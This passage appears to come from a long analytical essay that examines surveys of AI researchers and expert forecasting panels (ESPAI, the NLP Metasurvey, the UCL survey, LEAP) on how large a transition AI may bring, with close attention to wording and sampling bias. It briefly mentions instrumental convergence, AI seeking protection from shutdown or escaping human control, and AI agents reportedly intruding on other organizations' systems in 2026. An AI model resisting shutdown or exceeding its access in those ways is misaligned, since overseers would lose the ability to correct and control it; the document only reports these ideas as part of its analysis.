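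Even if a survey asked everyone both questions, one difficulty would remain. Respondents estimated the chance of explosive progress after HLMI whenever it arrives, not specifically after an arrival by 2047. Many might think that the timing of HLMI is connected to the speed of progress afterward. For example, a researcher might believe that HLMI could come early only if AI had already begun to automate its own development. That researcher would expect faster progress after an early arrival than after a late one, and so could consider 20% right on average but too low for HLMI that arrives before 2047.

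### When the wording moves the date by decades

The date is the weaker of the two numbers in the multiplication. ESPAI also asks about full automation of labor, FAOL, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. HLMI is defined by tasks and FAOL by occupations. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet respondents put FAOL much later in all three rounds:

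| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they list several differences between the questions that might contribute. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. They add in the preprint that some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have considered actual adoption despite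 the instruction to consider only feasibility.

When respondents named the jobs they expected to be automated last, the largest group of answers (91) fell under computer and mathematical occupations, ahead of the sciences (77) and health care (56). This suggests that many of these researchers expected work like their own to be automated last. The expectation matters for the intelligence explosion because its feedback loop depends on automating such work.

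Replacing high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with full automation of labor (FAOL) in the multiplication leaves the 10% unchanged but moves its date from about 2049 to about 2118. A reader who sees only the HLMI date will think that researchers expect a possible explosion within the working lives of people now in school, when the FAOL date is beyond the lives of nearly everyone alive. AI Impacts has usually led with HLMI. Its summary of the second round, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gives the date for HLMI and says it is "biasedly not including data" from the questions on full automation.

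The format of the question also had a large effect. The survey asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34. The team assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held the same views on average. The published date gives both formats equal weight, since nobody knows which is more accurate.

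The answers about human extinction are also inconsistent. The 5% median that Kestin and Soares compared with the answers of their Harvard audience came from a question that named no cause. Another group of 661 people estimated the chance that extinction or similar disempowerment would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. This chance cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to such an outcome. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to picture.

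Respondents also judged how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it, which gives a third way to estimate the date. If progress continued at the same rate, reaching human level would take a median of 19 more years. This is close to the 24 years implied by the combined HLMI answers and far from the 93 years for FAOL. It gives the HLMI date some support, though it relies on the same people's impressions.

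Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects as evidence that the forecasts are not accurate, because apparently unimportant changes of wording should not move a well-founded estimate by decades. They still think AI researchers are among the best-placed people to make such guesses. A statement such as "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is therefore incomplete without the question the researchers were asked. The shift toward earlier dates from 2022 to 2023 is better supported than either date. It appears under both definitions, and even the question format that produced the later date in 2023 gave an estimate of 34 years, below the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

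ESPAI has no comparable test for the questions about what follows human-level AI. The answer was 41–60% for the explosion argument and 20% for the two-year question. Some of the difference must come from the time allowed, "less than 5 years" rather than two, and some from the word "could" in the argument. How much comes from wording alone is unknown.

### Who answered, and who did not

In 2023 Grace's team collected about 21,800 names from six publication venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. The team received 2,778 replies from the remaining 18,459 people, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022.

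If half of those who replied hold some view, they make up 7.5% of the people invited. The true share among everyone invited could then be anything from 7.5%, if none of the non-respondents agree, to 92.5%, if they all do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone cannot rule them out. How well the replies represent everyone invited depends on whether researchers' views influenced their decision to take part. When Grace posted the 2023 results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader objected that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI's risks and may have left the survey unopened.

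The team took several steps to prevent this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. After a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate, the team offered every respondent $50 or a charity donation of the same amount. It also sent an announcement before the invitation and reminders after it.

In October 2025 Grace answered critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, partly with evidence about how many people quit the survey partway through. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and for each ordinary question, at least 90% of the people who saw it answered it. If many skeptics had quit when they reached the questions about extinction, these figures would have been lower. The evidence for the 2022 survey is weaker, since only 73% of respondents finished.

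Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. Some may have disliked what they saw. They could see at most the first three pages without answering, and only the third mentions extinction.

Grace also found that women took part at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in either direction. The survey therefore overstates how many researchers expect extreme outcomes, but only slightly, because women made up about a tenth of the population. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. Correcting for their lower participation would make the survey's predicted date slightly earlier.

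Her best argument is that people who have barely thought about smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a view of them. Among respondents who had given the social effects of such machines "a little" or "very little" thought, the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. Only 10.3% described the topic as a particular interest. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5% figure, but weaker evidence that the answers about explosive progress are unbiased. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of this type may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and such optimism might raise answers about the speed of progress even among people unconcerned about risk.

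Several researchers criticized the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will one day exist. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing risk carefully.

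His point about the assumption also applies to the explosion questions. A researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible could still put the chance of explosive progress within thirty years of it at 80%, because the question assumes that HLMI exists. The 80% is therefore not the share of researchers who expect explosive progress.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey, complaining that the questions about extinction did not specify a mechanism, or what the imagined AI could do and when. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation because she does not usually do extra work for strangers, and she suspected that junior people and those eager to be heard were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues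 found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were, which partly answers Mitchell's concern about who replied. Her point about the conferences still holds, because ESPAI surveyed people who publish at certain technical venues, and researchers who study the effects of AI on society may well think differently.

Other critics objected to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organizations associated with effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has put a growing share of its effort into risks from AI. Grace replied in the article that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think. In the *FAQ* she adds that money for this work has been easy to find, which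 leaves little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Even so, the choice of topics may not have been neutral, since a team with other interests might have asked more about wages or discrimination and less about extinction. But funding cannot easily explain why the median respondent gave an intelligence explosion within two years only a 20% chance, since someone trying to raise alarm would have wanted a higher figure.

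Grace herself names three serious weaknesses. Experts' predictions change with the wording of the question, respondents may have had different disasters in mind when they answered about "extremely bad" outcomes, and no survey can fully eliminate non-response bias. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether those who are reluctant to take part answer differently.

### How far apart researchers think they are

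In the 2023 survey, 671 respondents also said how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount", and 10% "a lot".

So more than half thought their views on when HLMI would arrive differed at least moderately from their typical colleague's. If the field had a settled view, most people would place themselves close to it. But people may disagree about the date and still agree about what would follow, or the other way round.

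Only one in ten respondents thought they disagreed a lot with the typical researcher, which seems low given how widely the forecasts vary. Many may not know how unusual their views are, or may assume the typical researcher is rather like them. Either mistake would help explain how a researcher could sincerely report, based on conversations with colleagues, that "researchers agree" about the future of AI.

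### Extreme outcomes as a clue to scale

ESPAI has no question about how large the change from HLMI would be compared with electricity or the Industrial Revolution. The closest is the one on long-run outcomes, which nearly everyone received in 2023 and 2,704 people answered. Respondents, again assuming that HLMI will exist, divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The best was "extremely good", for example if human flourishing grew rapidly, and the worst was "extremely bad", for example if humans died out. Between them came "on balance good", a roughly neutral outcome and "on balance bad".

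Extremely good and extremely bad outcomes would both be enormous changes, so a person who gives each a substantial probability may be very unsure whether HLMI would be good or bad but fairly confident that its effects would be vast. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

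Most of the researchers considered a vast change possible in both directions, but these figures do not show that most expected one. Someone who puts 1% on each extreme and 98% on the outcomes in between is counted in the 64%. The median probability for extremely good outcomes was 10% in 2023, down from 20% in 2016, and for extremely bad outcomes it was 5% in every round. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9% in 2023, down from 14% in 2022. But 38% of respondents put extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more, and about one in ten put them at 25% or more.

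Those medians don't show whether the typical respondent expected HLMI to be a fairly ordinary technology or a huge change, because the scale measures how good or bad the outcome is. A huge change can have mixed effects. The Industrial Revolution raised living standards beyond anything earlier generations had known, but it also brought child labor, polluted cities and more destructive wars. A historian could reasonably describe its overall effect as "on balance good", the second of the five outcomes. Researchers who expect HLMI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution might therefore put most of their probability on that outcome, and so might colleagues who expect something no bigger than the internet.

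The question is an even weaker test of the strongest reading, that people cannot picture the results at all. In ESPAI, 69% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some advanced AI systems in 2043 would frequently behave in ways that surprise humans. But machines already surprise people, and a person can expect many surprises from AI without believing that the world it leads to is beyond imagining.

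## Do surveys that ask for opinions instead of forecasts tell the same story?

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Their survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), asked whether respondents agreed with various statements instead of asking for dates or probabilities. One statement was that labor automation caused by AI "could plausibly lead to" economic and social changes this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution, a comparison that ESPAI's questions do not make. Of the respondents who took a side, 73% agreed.

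The statement is very close to the middle reading of the transition claim, and it is unconditional, unlike ESPAI's questions about what follows HLMI. But the result supports the claim less than the percentage suggests, mainly because of two words in the statement.

### What "could plausibly" lets in

A researcher could agree that such a change could plausibly happen whether they gave it a 90% chance or a 10% chance, since few people would call a one-in-ten chance implausible. The share of respondents who thought the change more likely than not could therefore be anything from zero to 73%.

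The answers of the other 27% are easier to interpret. They rejected, or leaned toward rejecting, the idea that change on this scale was even plausible before 2100. A few may have objected only to the part about labor and still expected vast change by another route, such as scientific discovery. The 73% figure meets only the lowest of the medical panels' cut-offs for consensus, and that consensus would be only that the change is possible.

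The 73% includes weak agreement, because the team offered no neutral option and told people with even a slight preference to pick a side. It excludes anyone who called the statement ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to say. On each statement, fewer than 20% of respondents gave such answers, so at least 58% of all respondents (0.8 × 73%) agreed.

Michael and colleagues sometimes describe the result in stronger terms than the statement supports. Their short label is "AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change", although respondents never saw the label and the statement allowed for change as late as the end of the century. Elsewhere they call the people who agreed "those who expect revolutionary societal change". A journalist relying on that phrase could report in good faith that three-quarters of researchers expect a new Industrial Revolution, even though the researchers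 were never asked whether they expected one.

Other answers suggest that these researchers considered many different futures possible. About a third (36%) agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said that this comparison was far too strong and that they would have accepted a milder one. Meanwhile, 62% expected an "NLP winter" within 30 years, with funding and job opportunities in their field falling to half their peak or less. Some of them must also be among the 73% who considered a new Industrial Revolution plausible. These views are compatible because, as Michael and colleagues point out, a winter could come if innovation stalls, but also if a few rich companies take over the research or NLP merges with the rest of AI.

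Not everyone who accepted the Industrial Revolution statement connected it with AGI. The team left AGI undefined and asked people to use whatever definition they preferred. 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% that recent work was a significant step toward it. But 23% of respondents considered change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution plausible and still rejected AGI as a priority, perhaps because they thought ordinary automation could be enough to cause that change.

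The sample is the weakest part of the study. The team sought responses from the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them, about 5%, answered. The team advertised the survey through a professional association's mailing list, Twitter, messaging channels, conference flyers and personal emails to senior authors, rather than inviting each person individually, and 37% of respondents heard about it through Twitter. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the association's members, while those in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. The survey also ran several months before ChatGPT's release, so it is better evidence of what one branch of AI research thought in 2022 than of what researchers think now.

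### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The "meta" in the survey's name, the NLP Community Metasurvey, refers to a second task. For each statement, respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 40–60%. Some of their guesses were far off:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
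| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| The field focuses too much on performance on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from neighboring sciences | 82% | 53% |

Respondents knew that their field was divided over AGI and whether models understand language. But they thought nearly half of their colleagues believed in scaling (using ever more computing power and data), when only about one in six did. This 30-point gap was the largest in the survey, so the average guess for the Industrial Revolution statement must have been less than 30 points from the true 73%, which puts it above 43%.

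David Bourget and David Chalmers, whose surveys of their fellow philosophers inspired this one, suspected that the received wisdom in a field often rests on "what most people think most people think". The scaling result is an example. A researcher who told a reporter in 2022 that about half the field believed in scaling would have been sincerely reporting an impression that colleagues shared, but the estimate would have been wrong. A claim that "researchers agree" about a vast transition could be wrong for the same reason. Michael and colleagues also found errors in the opposite direction. Respondents underestimated by more than 15 points the share of colleagues who thought NLP research was good for the world, so public discussion does not always make researchers look more optimistic than they are.

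### Is AGI inevitable?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) objected to asking researchers for predictions at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and that questions about the probability of extinction hide the uncertainty and diversity found in any science. They wanted to know instead what researchers hoped for, worried about and felt responsible for.

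They took 43,325 AI papers posted to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024 and identified 165,226 authors. They emailed invitations to a random 99,516 of these authors and kept the survey open from June 20 to July 22, 2024. They analyzed 4,260 responses, which they believe makes it the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Respondents included people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it, though 75% said their job mostly involved AI. More than three-quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

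With 4,260 responses, the margin of error from chance is only about 1.5 percentage points, so the bigger concern is who replied. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the survey. They analyzed responses from 4.3% of the people they invited. Both rates are well below ESPAI's, perhaps because the UCL team offered no payment. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer, and they caution against reading too much into the results.

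One of their statements was that AGI is inevitable. Of the respondents, 51% agreed or strongly agreed, 24% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 25% chose neither. The team gave no definition here either, so respondents could have been thinking of anything from a versatile office assistant to a machine that outperforms every human scientist.

The word "inevitable" distorts the count in the opposite direction from "plausibly", by lowering agreement. Someone who gives AGI an 85% chance might well deny that it is inevitable, because wars, regulation or a lack of money could still prevent it. So not everyone in the 24% who disagreed thinks AGI will never come, and the share who consider it likely may be well above 51%. But the statement has no date, so even someone who expects AGI in 2400 can strongly agree. It also covers only whether AGI will arrive, not what it would do to society, so the 51%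 does not measure the share who expect a transition on any of the four readings.

### One greatest worry

The best-known result of the UCL survey comes from an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents typed 3,718 answers, and the researchers sorted them by hand into categories, giving each answer up to three. The four most common categories are at the top of this table, followed by five that relate to advanced AI or loss of control:

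| Greatest worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI shares human values and stays under control) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| AI being unsafe in unspecified ways | 1.6% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

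The team concluded that only 3% of researchers are most worried about existential risk, and that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The team borrowed the phrase "normal technology" from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with earlier technologies that changed society gradually.

The 3% depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. One person whose answer they filed under general safety wrote that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", which is hard to tell apart from a worry about catastrophe. The five categories in the lower part of the table cover at most 12% of answers, since some answers may fall into more than one category. That is still a small minority, though about four times the 3%. No other worry was very common either. About one researcher in nine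 chose malicious use, the most common worry.

A person's greatest worry is also a poor guide to how large a change they expect. Someone who thinks AI will cure most diseases and multiply the world's output tenfold might worry most about privacy, while someone who thinks AI will make no more difference than the spreadsheet did might worry most about hype. Neither would be among the 3%, even though the first accepts the strong reading and the second rejects even the weak one.

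Some answers in everyday-sounding categories describe an enormous change. As an example of worries about jobs, O'Donovan and colleagues cite a respondent who predicts mass unemployment with perhaps "no way out", because AI may replace white-collar jobs entirely for the first time. That would probably change working life as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Yet the team counts this answer among the near- and medium-term social concerns that make researchers look "normal".

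Asking researchers for their greatest worry about AI reveals little about their expectations of AGI. Only 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk and alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The difference was larger for hype, which was the greatest worry of 2% of those who considered AGI inevitable and 10% of those who did not.

ESPAI's figures on extremely bad outcomes can be consistent with these answers, though they look very different. A person can take a 10% chance of disaster seriously and still name deepfakes as the greatest worry, perhaps because deepfakes are already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarize a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues, who asked 2,352 AI scientists how they rated AI's risks and benefits. Of these scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public, and 0.2% were indifferent.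 These ratings don't measure how large the scientists expect AI's effects to be, but they suggest that many don't see AI as an ordinary technology.

Public accounts of the UCL result have often dropped the word "most". Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) treats the share who named existential risk first as the share who worry about it at all. Read the same way, the survey would show that only 7% of researchers worry about jobs. The team's own summary for a British research program, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title's question with "Our survey suggests not". It also says the answers are valuable as a record of current perceptions of risk, not as predictions. That description is fair, so the answers can't be used to show that researchers expect a small change.

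The survey does support the word "normal" in another sense, because researchers' concerns resemble other people's. Researchers and the British public chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough, because the researchers lived in at least 92 countries and the figures for the public came from a British survey the year before.

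Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. O'Donovan and colleagues also say their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those at one remove. Their data cannot really test this, because they did not survey people at one remove, such as investors and executives, and the most distant group they did survey, the general public, was less positive about AI's benefits than the researchers were.

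The survey offers a partial check on whether working for a company changes researchers' opinions. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry. The two groups gave similar answers about whether most people understand AI's risks. These small differences suggest that employers do not determine researchers' opinions, at least about what is worrying, though people building the most advanced systems were probably a small part of the sample.

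### Doubts about scaling, and unfamiliar arguments

Skeptics of the transition claim often cite a survey done for a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 475 people answered, and 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Unlike "plausibly", the word "unlikely" at least means a chance below one half. A 76% share would count as agreement by all but the strictest cut-off used in medicine.

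Their agreement concerns a method, however. A respondent could think that present methods will fall short and that researchers will find better ones within five years. In the NLP survey, 83% of those who took a side denied that scaling would solve practically every important problem in the field, while 73% considered a new Industrial Revolution plausible. The two shares add up to far more than 100%, so many people must have held both views.

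It is also unclear what counts as a "current approach". If developers combine larger models with a new training method, one researcher will call that scaling and another will call it a new approach. Researchers therefore cannot check the 76%'s view against later progress until they settle that disagreement. In another question of the AAAI survey, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. That is a view about what researchers should do, and people who expect AGI soon have at least as much reason to hold it as people who think it will never arrive.

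In 2025, Severin Field surveyed experts to explore why they disagree about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. According to Intelligibberish, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same means of achieving them, such as resources or protection from being switched off. This idea is central to many arguments that advanced AI could escape human control.

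With about 110 respondents, the 21% could easily be off by 8 points in either direction. Even so, it suggests that most of these experts had formed their opinions without knowing one of the main arguments. According to the blog, such results could mean either that researchers are rightly concentrating on harms they can already measure or that most of them have not studied the question. Field's numbers don't show which is right. But they are a reason to give less weight to a majority of AI researchers on this subject, whichever side it takes, because people can build AI systems without knowing the arguments about where those systems might lead.

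In one survey, 78% of experts thought their colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe, while in the UCL survey 3% named existential risk as the greatest worry. The samples differ, but the same person could give both answers.

### Wanting AI to slow down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping work on the most capable AI systems. How well this result represents the field depends on the survey's sample and wording. Because the total combines support for slowing with support for stopping, it could consist almost entirely of researchers who want only a modest delay.

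Polls of the American public show how much results can vary with a question's wording. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, each with a differently worded question. The share of adults who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Timing and polling methods may explain some of that spread, but a bare majority among researchers could also look larger or smaller if the question were worded differently.

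In the summer of 2024, about four in ten respondents to the UCL survey disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. The difference between this 40% and the later figure of more than half does not show that opposition has grown, because the earlier question was milder, and respondents could reject the greatest possible speed without wanting a slowdown. Researchers do have new reasons for caution, since AI agents run by several leading companies intruded on other organizations' computer systems in 2026.

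Neither figure measures how large a change researchers expect. Researchers might want a slowdown because they fear self-improving AI could end human control, but also because they worry about fraud and cyberattacks or think the industry wastes electricity on unnecessary products. In the UCL results, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which suggests that the desire for speed can increase with the expected scale of change.

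## How do forecasting panels rank AI against electricity, farming and the rise of humans?

Unlike ESPAI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks its members directly how AI's effect on society will compare with that of electricity, agriculture and the rise of humans. In spring 2026, its experts gave AI, on average, a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040. They gave it a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and an 11% chance of an effect comparable to the rise of humans.

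### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run LEAP since June 2025 and plans to continue it monthly for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the panel and its first three surveys. They wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and they looked for them in four fields:

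| Field | Where the team looked | Experts who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Most-cited authors on AI, and authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences | 76 |
| AI industry | Contributors to the most advanced models, and staff of heavily funded AI companies | 76 |
| Economics | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of leading US economists, and attendees of conferences on the economics of AI | 68 |
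| Policy | Research staff of institutions that lead the discussion of AI policy | 119 |

These 339 experts answer alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament on world politics. Most of the public group had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. The team weights the public group's answers to match the US population.

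The team's lists for the four fields contained 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (about 7%) completed at least one survey. Most of the other experts who took part were probably recommended by people already invited. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, making up 28% of respondents but 14% of the original lists. Employees of the top AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of the lists. Weighting the responses to correct for both differences barely changed the main results, but this correction works only if the company employees who answered hold similar views to those who did not.

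The team also weights the four fields equally, so computer scientists' answers count for only a quarter of each expert figure. LEAP is therefore a poor measure of what AI researchers alone think, but a better measure of whether experts agree across fields.

LEAP's experts put in more effort than respondents to most surveys. Each receives $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions, whereas in 2022 ESPAI's organizers estimated that their whole questionnaire would take about 15 minutes.

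The panel's answers can also be used to test whether people who work for AI companies answer differently from people with less to gain. Murphy and colleagues compared the four fields in pairs, using all questions where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence against the idea that financial interest drives the forecasts, but it is limited because groups of about 70 people can differ moderately without reaching statistical significance, and only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

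### A Richter scale for inventions

The question about impact uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver introduced in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces Silver's definitions. Level 1 is like a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 4 is an invention that somebody pays for. As on the Richter scale for earthquakes, each level has roughly ten times the impact of the one below, and higher levels are correspondingly rarer.

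LEAP used the top six levels:

| Level | LEAP's description | LEAP's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Commercially successful and important in its category | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
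| 10 | An epoch-defining event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

Each panelist divided 100% among the six levels according to where they thought AI would stand at the end of 2040. In the first survey, in summer 2025, experts gave an average of 63% to level 8 or higher and 32% to level 9 or higher. The public gave averages of 43% and 22%.

LEAP repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for everything below electricity. The superforecasters gave almost the same answers, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

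### What the averages imply about agreement

The 70% for level 8 or higher is an average probability, not the share of experts who expect AI to match electricity. But for the average to be that high, at least 40% of the experts must have thought it more likely than not. If 40% were certain of it and the other 60% all put the chance at exactly 50%, the average would be 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. With fewer than 40% above even odds, the average would have to be lower.

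The same reasoning gives an upper limit for level 10. If 22% of the experts put its chance at 50% and everyone else put it at zero, the average would already be 11%, so fewer than 22% can think it more likely than not. The next table applies these limits to the transition claim:

| AI's impact by 2040 | Average probability | Share of experts who could think it more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
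| At least as large as electricity's (the weak reading) | 70% | 40% to 100% |
| At least as large as the Industrial Revolution's (the middle reading) | 35% | 0% to 70% |
| Comparable to the rise of humans | 11% | 0% to 22% |

The panel therefore leans toward the weak reading and against the middle one, at least by 2040, but the averages don't establish that a majority holds either view. They do show that at least 78% of the experts did not think a level 10 change, like the rise of humans, was more likely than not by 2040. That share would count as a consensus under all but the strictest of the medical cut-offs.

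The strong reading is about speed, which the scale does not measure. An impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's by 2040 would be fast, since that revolution took generations. But a panelist could choose level 9 because they expect AI to change work, education and war, without expecting economic growth to multiply.

The scale also has no level for the strongest reading, that people cannot picture the results at all, though level 10 comes closest. In the passage Zvi quotes, Silver's examples for that level include AI "wresting control" from humans and other forms of a technological singularity. LEAP's question left out those examples and mentioned only the rise of humans. Some futures at level 10 are also easy to picture, such as planets run by machines, which novelists have been describing for about a century.

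Level 10 does not necessarily mean disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey that asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. That 2% is well below the 11% for level 10, although it covers ten more years. The comparison is rough because the 11% is a mean, while LEAP usually reports medians, which a minority with very high estimates hardly affects. The question also leaves out disasters in which AI takes control from people without killing that many.

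How much of the spread in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement, and how much from doubt in each person's mind? Murphy and colleagues split the total variation into these two parts:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's averages

In the first three surveys, on questions that let people express their uncertainty, personal uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. Disagreement would account for none of the variation on the coin-flip panel imagined earlier and 81% on the divided panel, so LEAP's experts fall between the two.

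The experts also disagree about how much consensus there is. One wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the survey's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

### Who changed their minds

The experts' average for level 8 or higher rose from 63% to 70% in about nine months, but that could partly reflect changes in who answered. The institute therefore also compared the answers of people who took part both times. For each person it calculated an expected level, the average of the levels weighted by that person's probabilities:

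| Group | Mean expected level, 2025 | Mean expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. In 2025, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade, like social media. By 2026, the largest group (43%) thought it would most likely be a technology of the century. The share of experts who thought this level most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

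Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, so they may have had more to correct. The public had also badly underestimated it but hardly changed its estimate, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level.

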